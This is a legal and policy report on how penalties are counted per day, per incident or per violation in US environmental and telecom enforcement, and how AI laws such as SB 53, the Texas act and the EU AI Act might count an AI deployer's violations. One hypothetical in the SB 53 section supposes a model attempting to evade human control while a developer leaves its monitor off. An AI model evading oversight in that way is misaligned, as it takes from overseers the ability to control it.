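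Stopping a violation can also affect who can sue. Both acts let private citizens sue polluters for penalties, which go to the US Treasury. Gwaltney's last recorded violation was on May 15, 1984, about a month before two environmental groups sued. The Fourth Circuit let the case proceed, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that citizens must allege in good faith that a violation is continuous or intermittent, meaning the company is reasonably likely to pollute again. EPA can still seek penalties for violations that are entirely in the past.

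On remand, the Fourth Circuit considered each pollutant separately. It upheld $289,822 in penalties for nitrogen but rejected the remaining $995,500, for chlorine, because the chlorine violations had ended in October 1982.

Citizens must also give sixty days' notice before they sue, so that the company has a chance to comply. If the company permanently fixes the problem in that time, the notice works much like a cure period, in which a company can fix a violation and owe nothing. However, EPA may still sue. The Clean Air Act now gives companies less protection, because it also lets citizens sue over past violations if there is evidence that they were repeated.

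A company that keeps violating the law after it is sued cannot escape penalties by complying later. Tyson Foods bought an Alabama poultry plant in May 1986 whose water treatment system was inadequate and in poor repair. It kept the plant open while it spent more than $2.5 million on a new system, and one employee said it added a second shift. The violations continued for 21 months, six of them after an environmental group sued. The trial judge dismissed the case because the pollution had stopped, and said penalties would be unfair to a company that had acted in good faith.

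Kravitch reversed both rulings, reasoning that dismissing such cases would encourage companies to delay litigation while they kept polluting, and that good faith could reduce a penalty but not eliminate it. Tyson could have avoided penalties by closing the plant until it could meet its permit. In this report's terms, Tyson chose a patch when a rollback was available, and the court made it pay for the days the patch took.

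### ExxonMobil's 16,386 days

A much larger count came from a suit that Environment Texas and the Sierra Club brought in 2010 over ExxonMobil's refinery and chemical complex in Baytown, Texas. The case came to cover emissions between October 2005 and September 2013. According to a concurring opinion in the Fifth Circuit's *Environment Texas Citizen Lobby v. ExxonMobil Corporation* (2024), the trial judge found ExxonMobil liable for 16,386 days of violations and imposed a $19.95 million penalty. The count was more than five times the roughly 2,900 calendar days in the period because the complex had several plants, and the refinery alone had repeatedly breached its limits for 24 pollutants.

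An appeals panel then told the judge to determine which violations the plaintiffs could trace to their members' injuries, such as breathing problems. This cut the count by 78%, to 3,651 days, but the penalty fell by only 29%, to $14.25 million. The judge started with the $14.2 million that ExxonMobil gained by delaying four pollution control projects, added 10%, and subtracted about $1.4 million, according to E&E News' *Judge slashes Exxon’s landmark emissions fine*. The earlier penalty was based on the same estimate of the gain. Before the judge deducted $1.4 million for fines that Texas had already imposed, that penalty was $21.3 million (The Texas Tribune, 2017), about 50% above the gain. The number of days may have affected the markup, but it did not determine most of the penalty.

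The full Fifth Circuit upheld the smaller penalty in December 2024. In *The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Really Doesn’t Want to Decide*, Jaffe (2024) counts nine of the seventeen judges in favor of upholding it, though seven of those nine would have preferred the larger penalty. The Supreme Court refused to hear ExxonMobil's appeal on June 30, 2025, according to the Sierra Club. In *Harris County Attorney Menefee Responds to Supreme Court Decision Rejecting ExxonMobil Appeal* (2025), the Harris County Attorney's Office calls the penalty the largest ever in a Clean Air Act citizen suit. The penalty became final almost twenty years after the first violations it covered.

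### Building without a permit

The violations at Baytown were emissions, which plainly recur each day. The Clean Air Act also requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large plant or makes a major modification to one, and the permit may require modern pollution controls. Courts have disagreed about whether a company that skips the permit and runs the plant for twenty years violated the act only during construction or on every day since. The government generally has five years to sue for a penalty, so if the violation ended with construction, it can easily be too late.

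Environmental groups sued the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, over work on its coal plants in the 1980s. In 2007, two appeals courts differed on whether the suits came too late. The Eleventh Circuit held that the suit over the Colbert plant in Alabama was too late because any violation had ended with the construction. The Sixth Circuit allowed a similar suit over the Bull Run plant in Tennessee. Tennessee's rules let a company obtain a construction permit after the work was done, and the court concluded that TVA's duty to get one had continued.

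In *United States v. EME Homer City Generation* (2013), the Third Circuit took the narrower view, that the act forbade modifying a plant without a permit but not operating it afterward. The former owners of a Pennsylvania coal plant had modified it in the 1990s without the required permit and then sold it. The government was too late to seek penalties from them, and the new owners had not modified anything. The court also would not order the former owners to install controls, because they no longer ran the plant.

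In *United States v. Luminant Generation* (2018), a Fifth Circuit panel also held that the government had waited too long to seek penalties for work at two Texas coal plants, but could still seek a court order against the company. The full court agreed in 2019 to rehear the case, which vacated the panel's decision. Most appeals courts that have considered the question treat building without the required permit as a violation that ends when construction ends.

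### Releasing a model and running it

Releasing an AI model is somewhat like building a plant, and running the model is like operating one. Suppose a law requires a safety test before release and sets a penalty of $50,000 a day. A deployer skips the test and runs the system for 200 days. By the reasoning in *Homer City*, the violation ends with the release. If the release took one day, the deployer would owe at most $50,000, and the per-day penalty would work like a per-incident one. If the law instead left the deployer with a continuing duty to do the test, as the Sixth Circuit found in Tennessee's permit rules, the total could reach $10 million. A legislature could avoid the dispute by forbidding companies to release or run an untested system.

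The problem in *Homer City* could also arise when the deployer and the developer are different companies. A deployer that rents a model could argue, as the plant's new owners did, that it did not skip the test. Penalizing the developer might not stop the deployer from running the system.

The comparison has limits because AI systems can be changed much faster than power plants. A power company may modify a boiler every few years, while a deployer may update its model every few weeks. If each update counted as new construction, the five-year limit would rarely protect a deployer that was still updating its system. Faults at a plant also take much longer to fix. Under section 113, EPA may give a company up to a year to comply with an order, which would be far too long for a chatbot that its deployer can roll back in a day.

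Pollution is also easier to measure than sycophancy. A permit might limit a plant to a certain number of pounds of a chemical per day, and instruments can show whether the plant exceeded that limit. Sycophancy has no agreed unit or limit, so the parties would have to argue about which days had violations before they could count those days.

The comparison is weakest for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot switch off the copies other people run. A court could reasonably see the harm from those copies as the lasting effect of one act, the release, and the developer would have no way to reduce what it owed under a daily penalty.

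### Setting the amount

The number of violation-days sets the maximum penalty, and judges have wide discretion below it. The Clean Air Act requires them to consider the size of the business, the effect of the penalty on it, its compliance history and good faith, the duration and seriousness of the violation, any penalties already paid for the same violation, and the economic benefit of noncompliance. The Clean Water Act has a similar but shorter list. EPA's penalty policy, which the *Gwaltney* court used as a guide, adds the economic benefit to an amount for the seriousness, or "gravity," of the violation. EPA also reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations.

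Judges calculate daily penalties from different starting points. In the Tyson case, Judge Kravitch told the trial judge to calculate the maximum penalty and reduce it according to the statutory factors. In the ExxonMobil case, the judge started from the economic benefit and added to it. The resulting penalties ranged from roughly $1,000 to $7,000 per violation-day.

| Case | Violation-days | Penalty imposed at trial | Average per violation-day | Share of the maximum |
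|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gwaltney* | 666 | $1,285,322 | $1,930 | 19% |
| Simkins | 977 | $977,000 | $1,000 | 10% |
| *Allegheny Ludlum* | 1,122 | $8,244,670 | $7,348 | about 29% |
| ExxonMobil, 2017 | 16,386 | $19.95 million | $1,218 | under 4% |
| ExxonMobil, 2021 | 3,651 | $14.25 million | $3,903 | about 12% at most |

The appeals court in *Allegheny Ludlum* vacated that penalty and ordered a new calculation. The ExxonMobil shares are based on $32,500, the lower of the two daily maxima that applied during the period, so the true shares are somewhat smaller. A company deciding whether to stop a violation today would be wrong to treat the statutory maximum as the penalty for continuing another day. It might not be able to predict that penalty at all, since the average rate in the ExxonMobil case more than tripled when the judge counted fewer days.

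Judges can also penalize delay. In *Gwaltney*, the trial judge added a penalty for each day of unjustified delay in improving the plant's treatment system, including days when the plant stayed within its limits. Judge Winter approved this on appeal because the number of violation-days caps only the total penalty. A judge with the same discretion could penalize an AI deployer for each day it put off repairing a fault after a rollback had ended the harm.

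The economic benefit is what a company gains by complying late or not at all. If it keeps that gain, it has an advantage over competitors that paid for their equipment on time. EPA usually estimates the benefit with a computer model, BEN, which compares the company's actual costs with what complying on time would have cost. Costs that the company avoided altogether, such as wages for staff to run the equipment, count in full. If it only postponed a cost, the benefit is the return it could earn on the money in the meantime. BEN also adjusts for taxes and inflation and adds interest up to the date of payment.

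The calculated benefit depends heavily on the assumed rate of return. Ignoring taxes and inflation, a company that installs $1 million of equipment five years late gains about $821,000 at 12.73% a year, but about $338,000 at 6%. The trial judge in *Allegheny Ludlum* used 12.73%, although the company had earned less than half that rate on its capital. Judge Becker found that this might greatly overstate the benefit and sent the question back to the trial court. He also held that the calculation should assume the cheapest way of complying.

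A penalty that only takes away the gain is not enough to deter a company that might escape it. ExxonMobil's total penalties for the Baytown violations, including the earlier state fines, were about 10% more than its estimated gain. A company that expected the same terms but thought its chance of paying was below about 91% would expect to profit from delay.

The gain from delay may also be harder to estimate for an AI system. EPA can find out what water treatment equipment costs, but much of what a deployer gains by delaying a rollback is revenue from users who like the faulty version, and an authority would need the deployer's own data to estimate it. The advantage of basing the penalty on the gain is that the authority does not have to put a price on each harmful conversation.

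### Evidence on deterrence

Studies of pollution enforcement suggest that fines change behavior, even at plants that were not fined. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, compared water pollution violations at US pulp and paper mills with earlier enforcement in the same state. An additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, as other mills learned that it was willing to fine. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

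The study was not an experiment, so its result may partly reflect other changes that happened around the same time as the fines. It also relied on violations that the mills reported themselves, and some mills might have responded to the fines by reporting less, although section 309 makes false reporting a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. If the result carries over to AI, a fine against one deployer could lead others to fix their systems sooner. That seems plausible in a small industry whose companies closely follow each other's legal troubles, but only if they believe the regulator would fine them too.

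Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, studied penalties that rise for repeat offenders. EPA designates some plants with serious or repeated air pollution violations as high-priority violators, which exposes them to closer scrutiny and larger fines until they resolve their violations. The researchers used enforcement records to model how plants decide when to invest in pollution controls. In their simulations, pollution damage was 164% higher when fines did not depend on a plant's record than when they escalated, with total fines held constant. Escalation reduced damage in the model because it concentrated the threat of fines on plants with unresolved violations, which could escape it by investing in controls.

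The 164% figure is a simulation result, so it depends on how well the model describes plants' choices. Like Mookherjee and Png's theory, it gives some support to a rising daily rate. But the fines in the study rose with a plant's record of violations, not with each day of a single violation, and investing in pollution controls takes far longer than a rollback. A deployer might finish its rollback before the rate rose enough to affect its decisions.

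## Telecom fines by day, by outage and by call

Phone networks are a closer comparison for AI systems than power plants are. Like power plants, they run around the clock, but many of their faults are in software, and a company can sometimes reverse them within hours. Telecom regulators have penalized such faults by the day, by the outage and by the call.

The Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. 503(b), lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the main US telecom regulator, fine a phone company (a "carrier") for each violation or for each day of a continuing violation. It also caps the total fine for "any single act or failure to act." In the location-data cases described below, the maximum was $204,892 a day and the cap was $2,048,915. At the maximum daily rate, a continuing violation reaches the cap on its tenth day, and further days add nothing to the fine. The FCC can fine the carrier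 more only if it finds more than one act.

The FCC may fine carriers only for breaking rules "willfully or repeatedly," but it interprets both words broadly, as its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against AT&T explains. A carrier acts willfully if it intended the act, even if it did not know that the act broke a rule. A continuous failure counts as repeated if it lasts more than one day. Under an AI law with the same wording, a deployer could owe a penalty for a fault it never noticed if the fault lasted more than one day.

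### How the FCC counted location-data sales

Until 2019, the large US carriers sold access to their customers' phone locations, through middlemen called aggregators, to companies offering services such as roadside assistance. AT&T sold access to 88 companies, including two aggregators. Its contracts required the service providers to get each customer's consent, but AT&T relied on consent records supplied by the providers and did not check with customers.

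On May 10, 2018, the New York Times reported that one provider, Securus, had let law enforcement and prison officials locate phones without the owners' knowledge. A Missouri sheriff had used the service without legal authority, including to find state highway patrol officers. AT&T could not have detected these searches from its records, because their consent records looked the same as those for the service it had approved.

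Verizon immediately cut off Securus and the company that had supplied it, but did not fix the weakness that had allowed the known abuse. It kept selling data to 58 other companies for more than six months, and to another five for more than ten months, under what the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, called effectively "the same system."

In April 2024, the FCC fined the carriers for leaving that system in place. By then, the sheriff's searches were too old to penalize. The FCC treated each company that could still get the data as a separate continuing violation, which ended when the carrier cut off that company's access. It allowed 30 days after the Times article before it started counting days of violation. It charged $40,000 for the first day of each violation and $2,500 for each later day.

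The FCC used this method to fine Verizon, for example. For each of 58 buyers, it counted 174 days, charging $40,000 for the first day and $2,500 for each of the other 173, or $472,500 per buyer. The FCC's total implies that it counted 294 days for each of the other five buyers, or $772,500 per buyer. These amounts add up to about $31.3 million, which the FCC increased by 50% because it considered the conduct egregious. It had originally counted 65 buyers but removed two that had never received any data.

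| | AT&T | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers counted, including aggregators | 84 | 63 |
| Total before the increase | $45,812,500 | $31,267,500 |
| Increase for seriousness | 25% | 50% |
| Fine | $57,265,625 | $46,901,250 |
| Added by one more day with every buyer connected | $262,500 | $236,250 |

This method multiplies a per-day penalty by the number of buyers. It therefore rewards some kinds of partial containment, since a carrier that cut off half of its buyers would halve the penalty for each further day. But the FCC did not consider how much data each buyer used. Verizon pointed out that some buyers had stopped requesting data before it closed their access, and the FCC replied that they could still have requested it. AT&T argued that some of its buyers were reputable companies that posed little risk, but the FCC still counted them.

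Under this method, a developer that supplied a faulty model to 84 businesses would likewise owe less each day as it moved businesses back to the older version. If it instead added a filter that blocked 90% of harmful answers for all 84, it would owe as much as before, unless the authority accepted the filter as a reasonable safeguard.

The grace period worked like a cure period. Verizon would have owed nothing if it had cut off all 63 buyers within the 30 days, but about $3.8 million if it had done so a day late. Waiting another two weeks would have added only $3.3 million. This gives a company a strong reason to finish before the deadline, but a weaker reason to hurry after missing it. Mookherjee and Png's theory gives some support to the opposite design, a daily rate that starts low and rises. Thirty days would also be very generous for a chatbot that its deployer can roll back in a day.

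However, the carriers could not have responded to these incentives at the time. The FCC first proposed the fines in February 2020, and AT&T had ended its program in March 2019. When deciding whether to cut off buyers, the carriers knew the statutory maximum but not the daily rate, the grace period or the unit the FCC would count.

### One failure or many

AT&T and Verizon argued that they had each committed at most one violation, by failing to protect the data properly, so neither could owe more than about $2 million, the maximum for a single act. AT&T's fine was 28 times that amount. Verizon said its safeguards for the program were either reasonable or not, and the number of buyers was irrelevant.

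Two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Nathan Simington, objected that the FCC could reach a fine of any size by dividing one act into parts and counting them (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, 2024). He also thought large fines would drive companies that needed location data toward unregulated brokers. He would have preferred settlements in which the carriers agreed to better safeguards and the FCC monitored compliance.

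The FCC answered that its count was conservative, because it could have counted a separate violation for each of the tens of millions of customers whose locations were at risk. In an earlier case against two small phone companies, TerraCom and YourTel, it had treated each of more than 300,000 exposed documents as a separate continuing violation. That case settled, so no court tested the method.

In September 2025, the Second Circuit upheld the FCC's count of 63 violations. It held that the statute gives the FCC discretion, within reasonable limits, to decide what counts as a single act. Although Verizon had one set of flawed policies, it approved each buyer separately and could have cut off any of them, so each relationship it left in place was a separate failure to act. The court also doubted that a $2 million ceiling would deter a company of Verizon's size. It declined to decide whether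 the FCC could have counted every customer, which would have put the maximum in the hundreds of trillions of dollars.

The court links the number of violations to the decisions a company could have made. I find this more convincing than counting every record, because it gives the company a reason to make each decision. But it could also discourage useful controls. A deployer that can switch off a feature for one customer at a time can contain a fault more precisely than a deployer with a single switch, but an authority could also find that it committed many violations instead of one.

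The court noted that the sheriff appeared to have improperly obtained the locations of only 11 Verizon customers. The same weakness could therefore amount to one violation if the law counts policies, 11 if it counts known victims, 63 if it counts buyers, or tens of millions if it counts people at risk.

T-Mobile (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether courts should determine the number of continuing violations without deferring to the FCC, which had found 81 in the company's case. The Court turned the company down in December, according to *Supreme Court Denies T-Mobile Request to Pursue FCC Fine Refund* (Neenan, 2026). The Court therefore still has not ruled on how many violations one systemic failure can produce.

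### What the Supreme Court left to a jury

AT&T and Verizon also argued that the FCC had violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial in many civil cases, by finding them liable without one. The carriers paid the fines and appealed, and the appeals courts reached different conclusions. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.*

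The FCC won because its orders do not oblige anyone to pay. If a carrier refuses, the Justice Department has five years to decide whether to sue. If it sues, it must prove its case to a jury, which gives the FCC's factual findings no weight. The carrier can also contest the FCC's legal conclusions, presumably including the number of violations. The justices did not decide whether 84 and 63 were the right counts.

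The ruling lowers the cost of refusing to pay. An unpaid fine accrues no interest, the carrier owes no extra penalty for refusing, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid order against the carrier in other proceedings. If AT&T could earn 6% a year on its money, delaying a $57.3 million payment for five years would reduce the payment's present value by about a quarter, before legal fees. If the Justice Department never sued, AT&T would pay nothing.

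Commentators disagree about how much this matters. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, predicts that carriers will refuse to pay and argues that the FCC lacks the resources to bring all the resulting cases. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) also expects more refusals, but notes that trials are expensive and that an outstanding order can harm a company's reputation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) that the FCC keeps considerable leverage because it can still put companies through long investigations and publish detailed findings against them.

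Justice Thomas wrote in his dissent that when AT&T and Verizon paid their fines, no carrier had ever received a jury trial in a suit to collect an FCC fine, which suggests that the government has little experience with such trials. If a carrier now sees only a 50% chance that the government will sue and win, the expected marginal penalty in AT&T's case falls from $262,500 a day to about $131,000.

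A legislature could copy the FCC's procedure for an AI authority. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use it as a model for other agencies' penalties, and cites a brief that found similar procedures in at least eleven other federal statutes. Under that procedure, an AI authority could calculate a daily penalty in great detail and still depend on another department to collect it.

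The final cost of the location-data fines is also uncertain. AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile have all asked for refunds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Seeking Refund on FCC Location Data Fine* (2026). The Fifth Circuit will hear AT&T's request on February 2, 2027, almost nine years after the Times article.

### Outages

A daily rate is of little use for an outage that begins and ends on the same day, because a carrier that restores service after two hours is fined for one day, the same as a carrier that takes twelve hours. The FCC has often settled outage cases for a single sum.

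Two outages affecting 911, the US emergency number, show how these sums vary. T-Mobile paid $19.5 million after its network failed for just over twelve hours in June 2020 and at least 23,621 calls to 911 did not get through. In August 2023, a technician accidentally disabled part of AT&T's 911 network during a test, blocking more than 400 emergency calls over 74 minutes. AT&T paid $950,000 after the FCC investigated the outage and whether the company had warned emergency call centers in time.

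T-Mobile's outage lasted ten times as long as AT&T's and blocked nearly sixty times as many emergency calls, and its payment was about twenty times as large. T-Mobile paid roughly $1.6 million per hour and $830 per blocked call, while AT&T paid roughly $770,000 per hour and $2,400 per blocked call. A carrier could infer from these cases that a longer outage costs more, but could not work out the cost of one more hour.

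Rolling back a faulty change may not restore service right away. In February 2024, a faulty network change disconnected AT&T's mobile customers across the United States and blocked more than 25,000 calls to 911. AT&T reversed the change within about two hours, but full service took at least twelve to return because so many phones trying to reconnect at once overwhelmed its systems. A penalty that counted only the time before the rollback would have missed most of the outage. Counting until full service returned would also have given AT&T a reason to prepare for the reconnections.

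Optus, one of Australia's largest carriers, had two serious outages in less than two years. The first disabled its national network for much of November 8, 2023. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) found that 2,145 people could not reach Triple Zero, the country's emergency number, and that Optus did not make 369 required welfare checks on people whose emergency calls had failed. Optus paid more than A$12 million in penalties in 2024, or about A$5,600 for each person who could not get through.

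The second outage, on September 18, 2025, was harder to notice because ordinary calls still worked. A firewall upgrade stopped many emergency calls in several states and territories for about thirteen hours. Customers had told Optus's call center about failed calls earlier in the day, but staff did not pass on the warnings. When Optus informed the authorities that afternoon, it reported only about ten failed calls, and the number later rose to several hundred. Authorities linked several deaths to the outage, and ACMA opened an investigation.

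This second failure resembles many AI faults because the system appeared to work normally by ordinary measures while it failed a small group of people in danger. A per-incident penalty would have given Optus no extra reason to act on the first complaint rather than wait for the fifth.

### Deadlines for reporting an outage

Regulators can also penalize a company for reporting a failure late. Under the FCC's general rules, a carrier must notify the agency within 120 minutes of discovering a large outage, then file a first report within 72 hours and a final report within 30 days. Different deadlines apply to some services, including internet calling.

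An outage usually qualifies if it lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes (the number of users multiplied by the outage's length in minutes). An outage affecting 30,000 users for half an hour would meet this threshold, as would one affecting 10,000 users for an hour and a half. Combining duration and reach avoids some of the problems of counting either one alone. A penalty per user-minute would grow with each minute of delay, but more slowly as the carrier reconnected its customers. An AI authority could similarly count how many people used a faulty version each day.

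The FCC's reporting deadlines start when a carrier discovers an outage, not when it begins. This is fair to a carrier that could not have known about a fault, but it also gives a carrier with poor monitoring longer to report. In the second Optus outage, such a deadline would have started running only after most of the damage was done, unless a regulator treated the first customer complaint as discovery.

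The FCC also presumes that outage reports are confidential. This may make carriers more candid, because customers and competitors can't immediately read their accounts of what went wrong. But it also means outsiders can't easily check whether carriers are getting faster at restoring service.

A missed reporting deadline may not be a continuing violation, even if the outage itself was. In a 1980 case that the Second Circuit discusses, a radio station had a week to notify someone it had attacked on air, and failed to do so. The Fifth Circuit rejected daily penalties because the station had a single duty, which it could breach only once. Under an AI law that required disclosure within 72 hours, a deployer that missed the deadline might likewise owe nothing more for staying silent, unless the law said that the duty continued until the deployer reported.

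Outage rules can also miss faults that leave the network running. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, find that India's laws cover cyberattacks and data breaches but not AI failures such as biased decisions or gradually worsening performance. One of their examples is an AI spam filter that blocks legitimate calls. They propose mandatory reports of high-risk AI failures to a designated government body. Their reading of the law identifies a gap but does not show that reporting would shorten failures.

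### Calls

Penalties per call suit unlawful robocalls (automated calls that usually play a recorded message) because each call reaches an identifiable number at a recorded time, and the caller can stop at any moment. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a private plaintiff can claim $500 per unlawful robocall, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful, so a company that has made millions of calls can face very large total claims.

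The FCC's fines usually cover only calls that its staff have verified. Adrian Abramovich, a Florida telemarketer, made about 96 million calls in three months with false caller identification, and FCC staff verified 80,000 of them. The FCC started at $1,000 per verified call and added 50% for seriousness, which brought his 2018 fine to $120 million. That is $1,500 per verified call but only $1.25 per call made. The FCC doubled the starting amount for another caller, Scott Rhodes, who had targeted and harassed his victims.

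A deployer could expect similar treatment if an authority penalized only the harmful conversations it had examined. The total penalty would then depend as much on how many conversations the authority sampled as on how long the fault ran. The authority could avoid this by using its sample to estimate the number of harmful conversations each day.

The FCC also fined Steve Kramer, a political consultant, $6 million over calls he arranged in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting. Thousands of New Hampshire voters received the calls two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024. Lingo Telecom, a company that carried the calls, settled for $1 million. The FCC based Kramer's fine on the false caller identification, not the cloned voice, so it could use an existing count of calls and did not have to decide how to count AI outputs.

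The calls had ended before the FCC could act, so the fine could not have stopped them. It could deter other callers only if they expected to pay. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790. At that rate, a caller fined $1,000 per call would pay about three cents per call on average.

### Whether fines led to faster repair

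In each of these fields, regulators counted what they could establish afterward. The carriers' contracts showed the FCC who had bought data and when each buyer's access ended, so it could count the days for each buyer. It could count robocalls from phone records. Outages were short and affected many people at once, so a single negotiated sum was simpler than a rate.

Little of this evidence shows that fining by the day, the outage or the call makes companies fix failures sooner. The FCC could already charge nearly $200,000 a day when the Times published its article, yet Verizon took more than six months to cut off most of its buyers. Optus paid its first penalty less than a year before its second outage, which it was slow to notice. Both companies might have been even slower without the threat of a fine, and two cases are too few to settle the question.

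No published study appears to compare how quickly carriers restored service under different penalties. Shimshack and Ward made a similar comparison for paper mills, measuring violation rates before and after a fine. A researcher with access to the FCC's confidential outage reports, which record when outages began and when service returned, could test whether carriers restored service faster and discovered faults sooner after the FCC fined a competitor.

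## What AI laws count as one violation

The FCC could divide AT&T's failure into 84 violations because the Communications Act does not define a "single act." Some recent AI laws similarly set a maximum penalty "per violation" without defining a violation. Others make each day a separate violation, and the European Union's AI Act ties the maximum fine to a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The table compares the main laws that are in force or take effect on January 1, 2027. Two of them apply to large developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

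| Law | Maximum penalty | What it counts | What it penalizes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act | $5,000 | Each day | Unmarked AI-generated media, no detection tool | In force since August 2026 |
| New York AI companion law | $15,000 | Each day | No suicide protocol, no reminder that the chatbot is not human | In force since November 2025 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | $12,000 (curable) or $200,000 (uncurable), and $40,000 a day if the violation continues | Each violation and each day | AI built or used for certain harmful purposes | In force since January 2026 |
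| California SB 53 | $1 million | Each violation, undefined | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaches of the developer's own framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York frontier-model law | $1 million, then $3 million | Each violation, undefined | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | $20,000 | Each violation, by consumer or transaction | Missing notices, explanations and records | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
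| EU AI Act, Article 99 | €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned uses, less for other breaches | The infringement as a whole | Banned uses, breaches of other duties | Penalties available since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | The infringement as a whole | Breaches by developers of general-purpose models | Fines available since August 2026 |

### Laws that count days

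California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of AI image, audio and video tools to put a hidden marker in the media their systems generate, and to offer a tool that detects it. Under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.4* (2026), a provider owes $5,000 per violation, and each day it is "in violation of this chapter" is a separate violation. If the marker failed for 60 days, the provider would owe $300,000.

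This wording refers to days in violation of the chapter as a whole, so a provider could argue that it owes only $5,000 for a day on which it released ten million unmarked images. The Ohio court in *Detrex* read the original Clean Water Act similarly. The 2025 text fixes the amount at $5,000, but Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, a law firm's summary that includes two amendments from 2026, lists it as "up to" $5,000.

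New York's companion law covers chatbots that simulate an ongoing relationship with a user. Their operators must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties, regardless of how many users the operator has.

Under California's companion chatbot law, according to Orrick, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A company therefore owes more as more injured people sue. From July 2027, another California law will add penalties of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation of its child safety rules and $15,000 for each intentional one.

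Texas combines a fixed penalty with a daily one. A company owes $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation that it did not cure, or $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable one. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. If a court added the two amounts, an uncurable violation lasting 60 days would cost between $200,000 and $2.6 million. This resembles the mix of fixed and growing charges that Polinsky and Shavell's theory supports. Because the law sets minimums, a judge cannot reduce the daily penalty to almost nothing.

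California's $5,000 and New York's $15,000 are well below the $35,000 a day that would make the deployer in the earlier example roll back. Only the top of the Texas range exceeds that amount.

### One violation or sixty

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, and then follow it. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework."

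Suppose a framework commits a developer to monitoring its most capable model for attempts to evade human control, and the developer leaves the monitor off for 60 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million if this counts as one violation and $60 million if each day counts as one.

The best argument for counting a long breach of SB 53 as one violation is that California's AI Transparency Act makes each day a discrete violation and SB 53 has no such sentence. The two laws are only a few sections apart in the same code, and the legislature amended the Transparency Act's penalty section in the year it passed SB 53. Courts often treat a difference like this as deliberate. A judge can also account for the length of a breach without counting days, because the size of the penalty depends on severity. And courts tend to read unclear penalty laws narrowly, so that companies have fair warning of what they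 might owe.

New York's penalty amounts also support the developer's argument that a continuing breach is one violation. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one. If each day of a 60-day breach counted separately, the first day would cost up to $1 million and the other 59 up to $3 million each, for a total of up to $178 million. The higher amount seems meant for a company that breaks the law again, not for one in the second day of the same breach.

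A state could counter that the duty to follow a framework applies every day. Leaving a monitor off is more like running a polluting plant than building one without a permit, so even under the reasoning in *Homer City*, the violation would not necessarily end on the first day. Treating the whole period as one violation would also make the penalty very small. SB 53's large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that. The Second Circuit raised the same concern in Verizon's case.

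A court could also follow the Second Circuit and count the separate decisions the company could have made. If the framework promised a weekly test and the developer skipped eight, each skipped test would seem to be a separate violation, and the maximum would be $8 million. I find eight violations easier to defend than one or sixty. If someone switched off a monitor once, one violation seems more likely than sixty, given the contrast with the AI Transparency Act.

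Because developers write their own frameworks, a penalty for each broken promise gives them a reason to make fewer and vaguer promises. A developer that promises weekly tests risks many violations if it doesn't run them, while a promise of "regular" testing gives a court little basis for finding more than one.

This uncertainty may deter some delay. A developer that sees a one-in-five chance that a court will count each day as a separate violation faces an expected penalty of up to $200,000 for each additional day. The actual figure would be lower, because the state might never sue and a judge might impose much less than the maximum.

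Little enforcement exists to settle what counts as one violation. New York's frontier-model law has not taken effect, and only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Their lawsuits also seek penalties per violation, so they could produce an earlier ruling on how to count an AI system's violations.

Colorado's SB 26-189 covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it treats violations as deceptive trade practices, with penalties of up to $20,000 each, usually after a 60-day cure period. The state's general consumer protection act counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction involved. A deployer that failed to explain its decisions to 1,000 rejected applicants could therefore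 owe up to $20 million, whether it rejected them in one day or over 60 days.

Violations are harder to count when a deployer fails to tell consumers that it is using such a tool, as Colorado requires. A deployer can meet this duty with a single prominent public notice, so it could argue that a missing notice is one violation. The reference to each consumer makes that argument harder to win.

### Fines based on turnover

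The EU AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide turnover and does not multiply them by the number of days a violation lasts. Article 99, which national authorities mostly enforce, sets three ceilings: €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned uses of AI, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. The higher figure applies to most companies, and the lower figure applies to small ones. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

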